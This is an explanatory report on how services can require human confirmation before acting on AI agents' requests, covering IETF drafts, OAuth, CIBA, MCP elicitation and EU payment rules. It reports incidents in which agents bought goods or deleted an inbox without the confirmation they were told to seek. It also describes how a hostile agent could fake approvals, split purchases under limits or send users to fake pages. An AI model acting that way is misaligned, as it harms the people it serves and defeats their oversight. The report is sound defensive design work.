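# Human confirmation requirements for actions requested by AI agents

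## Who asks, who acts and who confirms

An AI agent is a program, built around a large language model (LLM), that uses tools or online services to act on someone's behalf. It may book travel, pay a bill or delete files. A human confirmation requirement is a rule that the service receiving an agent's request must hold it until a person approves it. A service may want such a rule even when the agent has valid credentials, because credentials show what the agent is allowed to do, and the person it acts for may want something else.

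Most of the engineering work on the subject is recent and unsettled. Much of it is in Internet-Drafts, working documents that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that standardises internet protocols. A draft expires after six months unless its authors renew or replace it.

### The flight booking

*CHEQ* (Rosenberg, White and Jennings, 2025), one of these drafts, describes a traveller who discusses with a travel-booking agent whether to fly business class or coach. After a long exchange, the traveller, who wants coach, says "go ahead and book it". The agent misreads the conversation, calls the airline's booking system and requests a business-class ticket that the traveller cannot afford. The airline must decide whether to sell the ticket or ask the traveller first.

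The error involves no attacker or stolen password, and to the airline the request looks like any other sale. In the draft's second case, which is worse, a customer gives a banking agent an account number, the LLM garbles it, and the money goes to a stranger's account. Rosenberg and colleagues conclude from cases like these that the confirmation step must not depend on the LLM, a requirement that shapes their whole design. Otherwise, the component that misread the traveller would also report what the traveller had confirmed. They last revised the draft in October 2025. It expired the following April without adoption by any IETF working group, but its airline example is still the clearest statement of the problem.

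The table fixes the vocabulary. The details in the right-hand column are illustrations added to the original story.

| Term | Meaning | In the flight booking |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | An AI system that takes actions with tools or services on someone's behalf | The travel-booking program |
| Delegating principal | The person or organisation for whom the agent acts and whose authority it uses | The traveller |
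| Target | The service, system or other agent that receives the request to act | The airline's booking system |
| Challenge | A demand by the receiving side for further human confirmation before it acts | "Do you want this business-class seat at this price?" |
| Challenger | Whoever raises the challenge: the target, a payment firm or another agent along the way | The airline |
| Approver | The human entitled to answer a challenge | The traveller, or an employer's travel manager |
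| Confirmation | An approver's yes to one described action | Yes to that seat, on that flight, at that fare |
| Standing permission | Consent in advance for a class of actions within stated limits | "Any coach fare under $400 is fine" |
| Mandate | A signed record of what a principal has authorised an agent to buy or pay | A signed order for one coach ticket to Madrid |
| Binding | The technical link that makes a confirmation valid for one exact action and no other | A yes to coach cannot release a business-class ticket |
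| Delegation chain | The sequence of agents through which a request passes from principal to target | The travel program hands the booking to a second agent, which contacts the airline |

The principal and the approver are often the same person, but not always. On a business trip, the traveller may tell the agent what to book while only a manager can approve the fare. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a review of research on agents, distinguishes the delegator, who grants authority, from the human operator, who approves or takes over on the delegator's behalf. It also distinguishes both from the people whom the action affects, who may have had neither role. An employer whose card pays for a traveller's private upgrade would be one of these affected people. Zhu and Cai want them to have their own channels for notice, complaint and remedy, which a confirmation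 prompt to the traveller does not provide.

The target can also be several machines or several firms. In the CHEQ design, the airline may run its own confirmation server, which shows the traveller the details and records the answer, or use one run by a third party the traveller trusts. Rosenberg and colleagues themselves call the third-party option "potentially controversial".

### Pausing, refusing and challenging

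Three quite different events can stop the business-class booking, and people tend to call all of them "human in the loop".

The agent's own software may pause and prompt its user for confirmation. According to AARP, ChatGPT asks for permission before actions with real-world consequences, such as making a purchase or sending an email. Such safeguards have failed. In February 2025 Geoffrey Fowler, a Washington Post columnist, found that Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, had bought him a dozen eggs without asking. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028*, he had requested only a price comparison, and the order cost $31.43. OpenAI told him it was examining why Operator "occasionally doesn't send confirmations". A year later Summer Yue, who directs alignment and safety research at Meta's superintelligence lab, told the agent OpenClaw to confirm before acting, but it began deleting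 her inbox anyway, Fortune (2026) reported. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer, according to Krebs on Security (2026).

These two anecdotes don't establish a failure rate, but in both, the system that made the mistake also controlled whether a human heard about it. Better-engineered versions have the same weakness. *The Human Escalation Mechanism (HEM) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026) proposes a protocol in which an agent hands a decision to a human when the decision exceeds its authorisation, when policy demands human judgement, or when the agent reaches the limit of its reliable competence. This would help an agent that can detect its own uncertainty, but the booking agent has settled on business class and may detect none.

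At the other extreme, the target refuses outright. Many websites already try to keep bots away through robots.txt, a file that lists which automated visitors may fetch which pages, and an airline could decline every booking that comes from an agent. The airline could also refuse selectively. An August article in Fortune (2026) describes a design in which the retailer checks each purchase at checkout against a signed record of the user's rule. If the rule forbids buying, the sale stops, even when the application has broader access to the account. In the same design, a bank transfer or a release of medical records could trigger fresh confirmation. The target has no need to ask for confirmation if it knows the principal has ruled the action out, but when the principal's wishes are unclear, a flat refusal would also turn away the traveller who did want business class.

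In a challenge, the target holds the request and will act if the right human approves it. A prompt in the agent's own interface cannot replace that approval, even when the prompt works. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) says that when an authorisation server, which issues access credentials, concludes that a request needs explicit user confirmation, it should either decline the request or obtain further authorisation from the user. The agent must not treat a click in its own interface as sufficient, because the target would then be relying on the agent's report that somebody clicked. According to the Internet-Draft *counter-sign* (2026), approval is typically a button in a chat tool or a flag inside one vendor's platform, and in many designs the service that requested the approval could also have fabricated it.

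The rule from Kasselman and colleagues is still a draft, but it has more institutional backing than the rules in the other drafts. According to the IETF's record, an IETF working group on the identity of software workloads adopted the document, and a working-group draft replaced it in September 2026.

### What valid credentials leave open

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro et al., 2025) gives the standard definitions of authentication and authorisation. Authentication confirms an entity's identity, and authorisation determines which actions that identity may take and which resources it may use. The paper adds auditability, which lets every party check that claims and credentials remain unaltered. Confirmation, which is distinct from all three, is an approver's yes to one described action.

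Suppose the agent in the flight booking example connects to the airline through OAuth, a widely used standard that lets a person give a program limited access to an account without sharing the password. The agent presents an access token. As Kasselman and colleagues describe it, one field of the token identifies the agent, another identifies the user it acts for, and others set the scope of access. The airline checks the token and finds it genuine. The traveller did grant it, and it does cover bookings, but all of this would be equally true if the agent had requested the coach seat. Such tokens usually serve for many transactions, so they allow more than any single transaction needs, and nothing in this token shows whether the traveller wanted the ticket the agent chose.

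Schrock (2026) argues in *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* that existing controls establish whether an actor is "authenticated and authorized in general", but not whether a specific action should happen or which accountable human approved it. In Schrock's example, a deceptive email persuades staff to change a payee's bank details. The change goes through approved channels in a valid session, so session-level checks detect nothing wrong. This gap follows from how tokens work, but the further claim that no existing mechanism fills it deserves some skepticism, because Schrock's company is named after the protocol in the draft.

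Narrow limits on an agent's permissions remove much of the need for challenges, but they catch only the mistakes that the principal foresaw. A token limited to coach, or to $600, would have stopped the traveller's business-class ticket without anyone having to confirm it. South and colleagues recommend this kind of limit for flight purchases, with the booking service storing the card and enforcing an explicit spending limit. However, a coach ticket for the wrong Friday would pass every check on cabin and price. South and colleagues concede that machine-readable permissions suit resources better than open-ended tasks, which are often impossible to list. Writing a rule for every way a booking can go wrong could take the traveller as much work as booking the flight.

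A confirmation may not come from a human. Rosenberg and colleagues do not try to verify that it does; they assume that a successful login is enough. Schrock's receipts prove that a key registered to a given approver signed the action, but whoever runs the directory has to link that key to a living person. Even a genuine confirmation shows only that someone accepted what the screen displayed.

### Earlier forms of the idea

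Organisations have long split sensitive acts between two people. For example, one clerk prepares a payment and another releases it. Schrock's draft applies this split directly to agents. The agent is the initiator, which may propose an action but never approve it, and a policy may require several distinct approvers. In the draft's example, an agent proposes a wire transfer of $2.4 million, which needs two human signatures under a rule for wires above $100,000. The consumer case has less separation because the traveller has no second person to approve the action, so the only split is between the traveller and the agent.

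Online services developed a different check, often called step-up authentication, which requires an extra login before a risky operation. A bank customer who is already logged in, for example, must log in again or use a second device to add a payee. An OAuth extension lets a service require this when a program is acting for a user. The extra login shows that the user is present but, as Schrock points out, it leaves no durable record of approval that the user, the service or an auditor could later produce, and a traveller can complete it without ever seeing the fare.

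South and colleagues addressed a problem that neither practice had faced, which is that the target often cannot tell whether it is dealing with an agent at all, let alone whose. They define authenticated delegation as an arrangement in which third parties can verify that the caller is an AI agent, that it acts for a specific human user, and that it has permission for specific actions. The user first logs in to an identity provider, a company such as Google that vouches for users to other services, and registers the agent there. Three tokens then do the work:

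- The user's ID token carries information about the human, as in an everyday login.
- The agent-ID token identifies the agent and can describe its capabilities and limits.
- The delegation token, which the user signs, refers to the other two tokens and sets out the scope of the authority, when it expires and how a service can check for revocation.

Sharing an agent's limits with the service it uses, rather than only stating them in a careful prompt, lets the service act on them too. South and colleagues imagine a physician's agent that logs in to a telemedicine portal with the physician's ordinary credentials. The portal gives the agent every record, including a video it cannot process. The agent then bases its diagnosis on the text alone and adds a caveat, which the physician overlooks. If the portal had received information about this limitation, it could have flagged the case for human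 review.

South and colleagues propose human confirmation as a supplement to policy rules. A service might allow what the policy explicitly permits, block what it explicitly forbids, and ask a human about everything else. They recognize that frequent prompts teach people to approve without reading. They offer a design with worked examples, but leave for future work how robustly an LLM can translate the user's plain-language limits into formal rules, which is a central step in the design.

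They also give a legal motive for verifiable delegation. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, a principal can be responsible for acts that a reasonable third party believes the agent had authority to perform, even if the principal never granted it. How courts will apply this to AI agents is uncertain, and verifiable delegation would let the airline check the agent's authority instead of judging by appearances. It can also work against the traveller, because a signed, checkable permission to book flights makes the mistaken business-class purchase look more authorised than before.

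The OpenID Foundation, the body behind a widely used login standard, continued the work in a community group and published the white paper *Identity Management for Agentic AI* in October 2025. The general problem was still open in August 2026, when Zhu and Cai concluded that the two leading protocols for connecting agents, the Model Context Protocol (for tools) and Agent2Agent (for other agents), improve interoperability but do not establish trustworthy delegation.

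### What the airline has to settle

An airline that wants to ask the traveller first has to make a series of design decisions, most of which constrain the later ones.

1. Which requests deserve a question? Rosenberg and colleagues suggest a setting on the airline's website that requires confirmation for flights over $100, which would catch nearly every international ticket.
2. How does the question reach the traveller, when the open connection runs through the agent that made the mistake?
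3. If the travel program passed the booking to a second agent, which of them relays the challenge, and whose human answers it?
4. What prevents someone from using a yes to the coach seat to release the business-class one?
5. How should the traveller respond to challenges: one at a time, through a standing permission, or by taking the task back from the agent?
6. When money moves, may the bank or the card network challenge as well as the airline, and who bears the loss on a ticket nobody wanted?
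7. What happens if the traveller insists on the purchase and the airline still declines, or if the airline insists on a human answer that the traveller regards as already given?
8. How good is the evidence that people who receive such a question notice the wrong cabin class before they press yes?

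## Deciding which requests need confirmation

### Telling agents from people

An airline that wants to require confirmation for bookings made by agents, but not for those people make themselves, first has to tell the two apart. Rosenberg and colleagues list three signals it could use today, though each has obvious gaps: the client ID that goes with an access token, the service account an agent uses, and the internet address a request comes from.

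A client ID is the name under which a program has registered with the airline. If the travel program connects through the airline's programming interface under its own registration, the airline knows which program is sending the request. If the agent instead logs in to the airline's website through a browser with the traveller's password, there is no client ID, and the session looks like a person clicking. An app that offers both a booking form and an agent may send both kinds of request under one ID.

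A service account belongs to a program rather than a person, so a request made through one comes from software. But that software could be an ordinary script with no LLM, and the airline can't tell from the account alone which traveller to ask. Internet addresses are the weakest of the three signals. Requests from a data centre usually come from software, but an agent running on the traveller's laptop shares the laptop's address, and some employees reach the internet through their company's data centre.

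Rosenberg and colleagues point to signed web traffic as a future option. Under this proposal, automated visitors would attach a cryptographic signature to their requests. A signature is much harder to fake than an address. However, it identifies whoever holds the key, probably the company that runs the agent, so the airline still needs another way to find out whose trip it is. It also helps only with agents that sign, and if signing leads to extra questions, companies have a reason to stop.

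The same incentive weakens any rule that applies only to agents. A service can avoid this problem by requiring confirmation for an action no matter who requests it, as European payment law does. The drawback is that people already at the keyboard have to confirm too, which seems tolerable for a large bank transfer but annoying for every $100 flight.

### Who may set the rule

In the CHEQ design, either the airline or the traveller must decide in advance which requests need confirmation. The traveller would do this on the airline's website, but an agent logged in to the traveller's account may be able to change the setting.

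European payment rules deal with a similar problem. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) sets out "strong customer authentication", which payment firms must apply when someone starts an electronic payment, unless an exemption covers it. The payer must supply two independent proofs from different categories: something they know, such as a password; something they have, such as a phone; or something they are, such as a fingerprint. For online payments, the payer must also be told the amount and the payee, so the step serves as a confirmation as well as a login. Customers can give a form of standing permission by putting a payee on a trusted list, and the bank may then skip the step for that payee. But changing the list requires strong authentication. An airline could similarly require confirmation for any request to relax its confirmation rule.

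Letting the provider set the rule raises a different worry, which is that it may have commercial reasons to make agents' lives difficult. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, build an economic model of who should control whether an agent may operate a user's account, and compare three arrangements:

- Under platform control, the provider can exclude agents at its discretion. Users and agent companies spend money adapting to a platform, and once they have spent it the platform can threaten to shut them out or demand a share of the gains. They foresee this and invest less.
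- Under user control, the account holder has a protected right to use an agent. Investment recovers, but the agent company doesn't bear all the harm its product causes to the platform or to other users, so it spends too little on safety.
- Under certified delegation, an agent that meets checkable standards, such as explicit authorisation, revocability and limits on how often it sends requests, gets protected access. The platform may still refuse agents that fail.

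Zhang and Xu prefer the third arrangement in many settings. Their simulations support it, but they chose the parameter values themselves and say that the simulations don't estimate any real dispute. Although their model is about refusing agents rather than questioning them, the argument carries over to some extent. An airline that dislikes price-comparing agents could challenge every booking they make and say it was for safety, and some customers would give up.

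Their two motivating cases also suggest that which requests need confirmation depends on the service. In the dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity over shopping agents, the shopper and the shop get most of the value and bear much of the risk, so the shopper's confirmation can settle whether to buy something. In the dispute over the agent Doubao inside the messaging service WeChat, the agent could read messages from people who never agreed to it, and an account holder who confirms a request can't consent for everyone else in a group chat.

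The law can set a minimum, as it does with strong authentication, and it can also stop providers from asking too often. Under the European Commission's regulation, a bank's dedicated interface for outside payment services must not create obstacles to them, such as extra checks of the consent that customers gave those services. When a customer views balances or the last 90 days of payments through an outside service, the bank must require strong authentication the first time and again once 180 days have passed. In between, it may require it only if it has documented evidence of unauthorised or fraudulent access, and it must justify its reasons to the national regulator on request. These provisions cover payment accounts, so they would not apply to the airline.

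### Six grounds for a challenge

Schrock's draft on authorization receipts contains a usable list of six reasons for involving a human. The agent can attach one of them to the request it sends to an approver. The examples below were added for this report.

| Reason | Meaning in the draft | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversibility | Nobody can undo the action once it happens | The agent picks a non-refundable fare |
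| Magnitude | The amount or scope exceeds what the agent should handle alone | The agent requests a $40,000 transfer from an account that rarely pays out more than $500 |
| Uncertainty | The agent's confidence in its own assessment is too low | The traveller said "the Friday flight", and the trip could start on either of two Fridays |
| Novelty | The action or the other party has no precedent in the agent's history | The agent wants to pay an account number it has never used |
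| Lack of authority | The action needs authority that the agent never received | The agent picks a fare that only the travel manager may approve |
| A fixed rule | A rule requires approval and none of the other five reasons explains why | The bank sends one transfer in every hundred to a human as a spot check |

The list describes what an agent reports, and a target that uses it will have different information. The airline knows better than the agent whether a fare is refundable. It may also have years of the traveller's bookings, all in coach, so a business-class request would look novel even if the airline had never dealt with this agent. It knows the price but not whether the traveller can afford it. The airline mostly can't see the agent's uncertainty, and here the agent's report wouldn't have helped either, because the agent had misread the conversation without noticing.

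Schrock sensibly restricts how agents give reasons for these requests. When a fixed rule triggers the request but another reason also applies, the agent must give the other reason and name the rule beside it. For a wire transfer above $100,000, the approver would see "magnitude" and the rule's identifier, which is more useful than "policy requires approval". The agent may add a note of up to 280 characters, but the approver's screen must label it as an unverified claim, because an attacker who controls the agent can write anything there. A service must not use the stated reason to lower a threshold or skip an approver, since a compromised agent could then get past the check by giving a false reason. Schrock also warns against inferring anything from a missing reason, because the field is optional.

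### Limits on totals

A limit that applies to each request separately is easy to get around, even by accident. Suppose an airline asks for confirmation of any booking above $100. The agent orders a $90 ticket, gets no reply because the connection times out, and tries again seven times. The traveller now owes $720, but no single request was large enough to require confirmation. An attacker who had taken over the agent would split the purchase on purpose to stay under the limit.

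So the airline also needs a limit on total spending or the number of bookings. Schrock recommends "velocity rules" of this kind, along with thresholds and lists of approved actions, to handle volume without asking people about everything. The total can reset every week or whenever a human confirms something. A weekly limit of $300 is easy to explain, but it would let a faulty agent spend $300 every week for a year without anyone checking. If the total resets only on confirmation, a person has to check once spending reaches a fixed amount, however slowly it builds up, but ordinary small purchases will also eventually trigger a confirmation request.

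Someone must then decide what counts towards the total. The European payment exemptions have a cumulative limit, and the European Banking Authority's *Application of the Low Value Transaction Limits* records a bank's questions about how to apply it. The bank asked whether the limits apply to the whole account or separately to each person authorised to use it, and whether card payments and credit transfers count together. The choice matters more with agents because adding another one is easy. A traveller who uses three agents, each with its own $300 allowance, has permitted $900 in total.

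Even a limit on the whole account covers only one company. The airline can't see the hotel and rental car that the same agent booked elsewhere, but the bank that issued the card can see all three. A European payments law provisionally agreed in late 2025 would require payment firms to offer spending limits, according to A&O Shearman's *European Council and Parliament reach provisional agreement on EU payments package*.

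### When a question is worth its cost

A booking can be large, unusual and non-refundable and still not be worth a question, if it is almost certainly what the traveller wanted. Asking helps only when the request is wrong and the person notices. It takes up attention every time, and it sometimes loses a good booking because the fare rises while the traveller is asleep. A simple comparison of expected costs puts these together. The service should challenge when

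p·d·L > c + (1 − p)·a·v

where

- p is the chance that the request is wrong,
- d is the chance that the person notices the error when asked,
- L is the loss if a wrong request goes through,
- c is the cost of the person's attention,
- a is the chance that delay loses a good request,
- v is the value of that request to the person.

The left side is the average loss that a challenge prevents. On the right, c applies to every challenge, but the harm from delay applies only to good requests, because losing a wrong request does no harm.

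In this invented example, an AI agent requests a booking that has a 2% chance of being wrong. If the airline asks the traveller to confirm, the traveller has a 60% chance of noticing an error that would otherwise cause a $400 loss. Asking takes $0.50 worth of attention, and the delay has a 5% chance of losing a good booking worth $60 to the traveller. Asking prevents 0.02 × 0.6 × $400 = $4.80 of expected loss and costs $0.50 + 0.98 × 0.05 × $60 = $3.44, so the airline should ask. If only 0.5% of the agent's bookings are wrong, asking prevents $1.20 and costs about $3.49, so the airline should let the booking through. With the other figures unchanged, the expected benefit and cost of asking are equal at an error rate of about 1.4%, or one booking in 70.

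The table changes one more number at a time.

| Case | Loss prevented | Cost of asking | Challenge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% of bookings wrong | $4.80 | $3.44 | Yes |
| Same, but only 40% of travellers notice | $3.20 | $3.44 | No |
| Same as the first, but a partial refund cuts the loss to $250 | $3.00 | $3.44 | No |
| 0.5% of bookings wrong | $1.20 | $3.49 | No |
| Same, but a quick answer cuts the risk from delay to 1% | $1.20 | $1.10 | Yes |

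In the first case, delay accounts for $2.94 of the $3.44, so an airline that wanted to ask more often would gain more by reaching the traveller quickly than by shortening the question. The refund case shows that a service can sometimes replace a challenge with a cancellation period, which reduces the loss without interrupting anyone.

The formula also explains most of the six grounds. Irreversibility and magnitude raise L, while uncertainty and novelty raise p. Lack of authority is an exception. If only the travel manager may approve a fare, the airline needs the manager's answer even when the formula favours going ahead.

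The formula leaves out several things. It ignores the possibility that people will reject good requests by mistake. It also relies on an average, which is a poor guide to a loss someone could never recover from, such as the loss of their life savings. It makes sense to ask for confirmation in those cases even when the formula doesn't require it. Finally, the formula adds up everyone's costs, although the airline, the bank and the traveller each bear only some of them.

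The biggest omission is probably that d isn't fixed. Schrock calls rubber-stamping the usual way that human checks fail under volume, and if he's right, each extra question makes people less likely to catch a problem in the next one. A service that judged every request separately could therefore ask so many questions that none was worthwhile, even if each seemed worthwhile on its own. A simpler objection, as the Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI and the rewiring of payment regulation* points out, is that people use purchasing agents to reduce their own input, and they lose much of that benefit if they have to confirm every step.

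### The European payment exemptions

The European Commission's payment rules, which have applied since September 2019, set out in detail when a human check can be skipped. They don't mention AI agents, but they set limits on single payments and on totals, as well as thresholds that depend on measured fraud.

A payment firm may skip strong authentication for remote payments, such as online purchases, of up to EUR 30. The payer's earlier remote payments since the last strong authentication must also either total no more than EUR 100 or number no more than five. For contactless payments in shops, the limits are EUR 50 for a single payment and either EUR 150 in total or five payments in a row.

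The remote limits are a little looser than they look because they count only earlier payments. Read literally, the EUR 100 limit allows four payments of EUR 30 without authentication, since the first three total EUR 90. The fifth needs authentication. Under the alternative test, which counts payments, even a sixth would be exempt, bringing the total to EUR 180.

A separate exemption covers larger remote payments, and here the firm's own fraud record determines how much it may let through.

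| Largest payment the firm may exempt | Maximum fraud rate, cards | Maximum fraud rate, credit transfers |
|---|---|---|
| EUR 100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| EUR 250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| EUR 500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

The fraud rate is the value of unauthorised or fraudulent remote payments divided by the value of all remote payments of the same type, over a rolling 90 days. Fraudulent payments count even if the firm later recovers the money, and the calculation includes both strongly authenticated and exempt payments. A firm with a card fraud rate of 0.05% could exempt card payments up to EUR 250. To exempt payments up to EUR 500, it would have to cut the rate to 0.01%.

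A good record isn't sufficient by itself. The firm must also score each payment in real time, and it can't use the exemption if it finds any of the following:

- abnormal spending or behaviour by the payer,
- unusual information about the payer's device or software,
- malware in the session,
- a known fraud pattern,
- an abnormal location for the payer,
- a high-risk location for the payee.

An agent could set off the first two because it may shop at odd hours from a server in another country. A firm that exceeds its permitted rate must tell the regulator immediately. If it exceeds the rate for two consecutive quarters, it loses the exemption for that band until it has had one quarter at or below the limit. Auditors check the method and the reported rates at least once a year.

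These limits are strict by the standard of the cost rule. At the maximum fraud rate for each amount, the expected loss is EUR 0.13 on a card payment of EUR 100, EUR 0.15 on EUR 250, and EUR 0.05 on EUR 500. All are well below the $0.50 that the worked example assigned to attention alone. The comparison is rough, because strong authentication has already stopped some of the fraud that a firm would otherwise record, so the risk without any checks would be higher. Still, it suggests that the regulators wanted more than a balance between an individual customer's time and money.

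The new Payment Services Regulation (PSR), which would require spending limits, hasn't changed these numbers yet. The Council of the EU adopted its position in late October 2026, and Parliament has provisionally scheduled its vote for 14 December, according to The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026). Most of the regulation would apply 21 months after it enters into force, so in late 2028 at the earliest. Zammit and Savona, of the law firm WH Partners, report that the agreed text keeps strong authentication and clarifies the exemptions for low-value payments, trusted payees and risk analysis. The text also requires the EBA to update the technical standards, which contain the euro limits and fraud rates, so these numbers could change even if the principles stay the same. PwC Legal says most of the new standards are due 12 to 18 months after the PSR enters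 into force.

### Why agents have no such schedule yet

Payment firms can run this system because the law requires them to collect the data. At least every quarter, they record the value of fraudulent payments and of all payments, separately for strongly authenticated payments and for each exemption. They also record average payment sizes and how often they used each exemption. Victims help identify fraud because they have a good reason to report strange charges on their statements.

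Services lack most of what they need to calculate error rates for agents. They have to know how many requests came from agents, and the signals for recognising them are unreliable. They also need a definition of an error. The European rates count unauthorised and fraudulent payments, and a business-class ticket that the traveller's own agent bought by mistake may be neither. The Solicitors Journal found no specific guidance on liability when an agent misinterprets its instructions, over-orders or pays the wrong merchant. Outside payments, there may be no common unit for measuring errors. A deleted email has no agreed price, for example, so a service can't calculate errors as a share of total value. Error rates may also go out of date quickly, because a new model can behave differently from the one it replaces.

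A large airline could still use its own bookings to estimate the product of p and d, which is the share of requests that are wrong and that the traveller catches. The cost rule depends on p and d mainly through this product. The right side of the rule also contains p, but this hardly matters when errors are rare; cutting p from 2% to 0.5% raised the cost of asking by less than five cents. If the airline challenged a random sample of agent bookings, the share that travellers rejected would estimate the product, although travellers who had simply changed their minds would inflate it. In the worked example, 1,000 challenges would produce about 12 rejections if 2% of bookings were wrong, and about three if 0.5% were. Schrock already recommends tracking how often approvers refuse, because a check that never leads to a refusal may be a formality.

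A low refusal rate could mean that the agent is accurate or that nobody is reading the requests. To tell which, Schrock suggests drills in which approvers who have agreed to take part are sometimes shown details that don't match the action. The share who notice is an estimate of d. These measurements need many answers, so a service that rarely receives a certain request, such as one to close an account, could wait years for enough of them. It will have to set the rule for those actions by judgement.

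## How a service puts its question to a person

An airline that wants to ask the traveller about the business-class ticket has an open connection only to the agent that misread the conversation. The traveller may be watching the agent work or may have closed the laptop an hour ago. There are at least five designs for getting the question to the traveller. They differ mainly in how much of the exchange passes through the agent, and in whether the person approves an action, a login or a period of access.

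### The flight booking under CHEQ

Under CHEQ, a person answers at a confirmation server rather than through the agent. In the first version of their draft, from July 2025, Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a traveller booking a $1,200 overnight flight from Newark to Madrid.

1. The agent asks the airline to book the flight and presents its access token. The airline recognises an agent, finds that its rules require confirmation, and doesn't sell the ticket.
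2. The airline replies "202 Accepted". Despite the name, this standard web code means only that a server has received a request and hasn't finished with it. The reply contains three web addresses: one for the confirmation server, one for the held booking, and one where the agent can later collect the result. From here on, the traveller's money is safe unless somebody says yes.
3. The agent's ordinary code passes the addresses to the traveller's browser. The LLM doesn't handle them, so it can't garble them the way it might garble an account number.
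4. The traveller logs in at the confirmation server, which establishes who is answering.
5. The confirmation server fetches the booking details straight from the airline, which has signed them. The agent doesn't supply this text, so it can't pass off a business-class seat as coach, and the signature would expose any change along the way.
6. The traveller reads the details and accepts or rejects them. After a yes, the confirmation server adds its own signature and sends the record to the airline, which can produce it later if the traveller denies having agreed. After a no, it sends a short rejection without a signed record.
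7. Meanwhile, the agent keeps checking the third address. Once the airline has the answer, the agent collects the result and tells the traveller. The airline gets the answer from the confirmation server, so an agent that wrongly believes the traveller said yes can't complete the purchase.

Even when the service routes its question carefully, the person may miss a mistake if the screen leaves out the relevant detail. The draft's sample record lists the flight number, date and price, but not the cabin, which is the only thing the agent got wrong. A traveller who knows what coach costs would probably question the $1,200 price, but another might attribute it to flying in August. The record doesn't name the customer either, so the airline has to keep track of whose booking each address belongs to and check that the same person logged in. The record also has no expiry time, so if the traveller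 answers the next morning and the fare has risen, the airline must either honour the old price or ask again.

An agent can still keep the question from reaching the traveller by not passing on the addresses. The booking then stays on hold, which is safer than completing it without confirmation, though the traveller may lose a ticket they wanted. A hostile agent could instead send the traveller to a fake confirmation page that collects their password. A third-party confirmation service shared by many companies would give people a single familiar address to look for, but Rosenberg and colleagues also expect that companies will commonly run their own.

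The confirmation page can also collect information that the LLM should never see. In the draft's banking example, the agent calls a "transfer funds" function without an account number or an amount, and the customer types both into the bank's own page. A voice version is weaker because the software that reads the details aloud and reports the spoken yes may run together with the agent. In that case, the answer passes through the agent's system, which the design is meant to prevent.

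The first version of the draft by Rosenberg and colleagues left the signature format undecided, so two companies that built from it could each have produced records that the other couldn't check. The draft expired in April 2026.

### A fresh login

*OAuth 2.0 Step Up Authentication Challenge Protocol* (Bertocci and Campbell, 2023), better known as RFC 9470, defines an OAuth extension that lets a service tell a program that its user's last login was too weak or too long ago. For example, when an agent tries to book a flight, the airline can reject the request with an error code, and may specify the kind of login it requires or the maximum age of a login in seconds. The agent then sends the traveller to the authorisation server to log in again. The server issues a new token that records how and when the traveller logged in, and the agent repeats its request with that token.

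Requiring a recent login helps against a stolen token, because a thief who has only the token can't complete the login. It does little when the agent has misread the conversation. Suppose the airline accepts logins up to 300 seconds old. The traveller logs in at 10:00 to buy a coach ticket, and at 10:03 the agent requests business class. The login is 180 seconds old, so the second request passes. The RFC 9470 challenge also has no field for the details of an action, so an airline that wants to display the fare needs another mechanism.

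### A prompt on the traveller's phone

The OpenID Foundation's *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow* (2021), or CIBA, puts the question on the user's own device. A program, called the client, sends a login service something that identifies the user, such as a phone number or an email address. The login service replies with a request number and an expiry time, and sends a prompt to the user's phone, where the user approves or refuses. Depending on the setup, the client checks back for the result or the login service notifies it.

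CIBA suits a traveller who has left the conversation because it doesn't need an open browser. How much it protects the traveller depends on whether the airline or the agent is the client. If the airline is the client, it sends the question through the login service to the traveller's phone, and the agent can't block or reword it. If the agent is the client, the same program that misinterpreted the traveller's request starts the question and can supply its text.

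CIBA allows a short "binding message", which appears both on the phone and on the screen where the transaction began, so that the user can match the two. The specification's example is W4SCT. A code like this would show the traveller that the prompt belongs to the booking in progress, but not which cabin the booking is for.

Anyone who can start a request can keep sending prompts to the owner's phone, perhaps until the owner approves one. To prevent this, a login service can require a secret user code before it sends a prompt. The code doesn't stop the agent if the traveller has shared it with the agent.

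### A form or a web page

In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools, "elicitation" means a service asking a user a question. In the flight booking example, the airline would run an MCP server, and the travel program would contain an MCP client, the code that communicates with the server. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026), part of the specification dated 28 July 2026, gives the airline two ways to ask.

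In form mode, the airline sends a message and a list of fields, and the client turns them into a form. The fields can hold text, numbers, yes-or-no values or choices from a list. The client must make clear which server is asking and let the user review the answers before sending them. But the answers come back through the client, so the airline has to trust that the agent's side showed the form to a person. For a purchase, this conflicts with Kasselman and colleagues' rule that a click in the agent's own interface isn't enough. Another risk is that a yes-or-no field could appear with its box already ticked, because fields may default to yes and clients that support default values should fill them in beforehand.

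In URL mode, the airline sends a web address, and the traveller answers on the airline's own page. Servers must use this mode for passwords, payment details and similar secrets. The client must show the full address and get the traveller's consent before opening it. It must also open the page in a way that prevents both the client and the LLM from reading the contents or what the traveller types. The airline must not put personal information in the address. It also must not send a link that opens a page already logged in, because a malicious client could use that link to impersonate the traveller.

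In both modes, the client returns one of three values:

- "Accept" means that the user submitted the form or agreed to open the page.
- "Decline" means that the user explicitly refused.
- "Cancel" means that the user closed the window without choosing, or that the page failed to load.

The third value, cancel, lets the airline ask again later, whereas after a decline it might offer a coach seat. If the only values were yes and no, the airline would have to count a page that failed to load as a refusal.

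The July version also changed how a server sends its question. Before then, an MCP server could send the question as a separate request while it was still working on the agent's request. Under Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026), the airline instead ends the agent's request with a reply that it needs more input. The reply contains the question and usually a block of data called "requestState", which only the airline can interpret. The client gets the traveller's response and sends the original request again with the response and the unchanged block. The airline can store what it needs in the block, so it doesn't have to keep a record of the request while it waits.

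A client has to declare which modes it supports, and the airline may not send a question in any other mode. If the travel program supports only forms, or no questions at all, the airline has to refuse the booking or reach the traveller some other way, such as through its own app.

### Waiting, and asking the agent why

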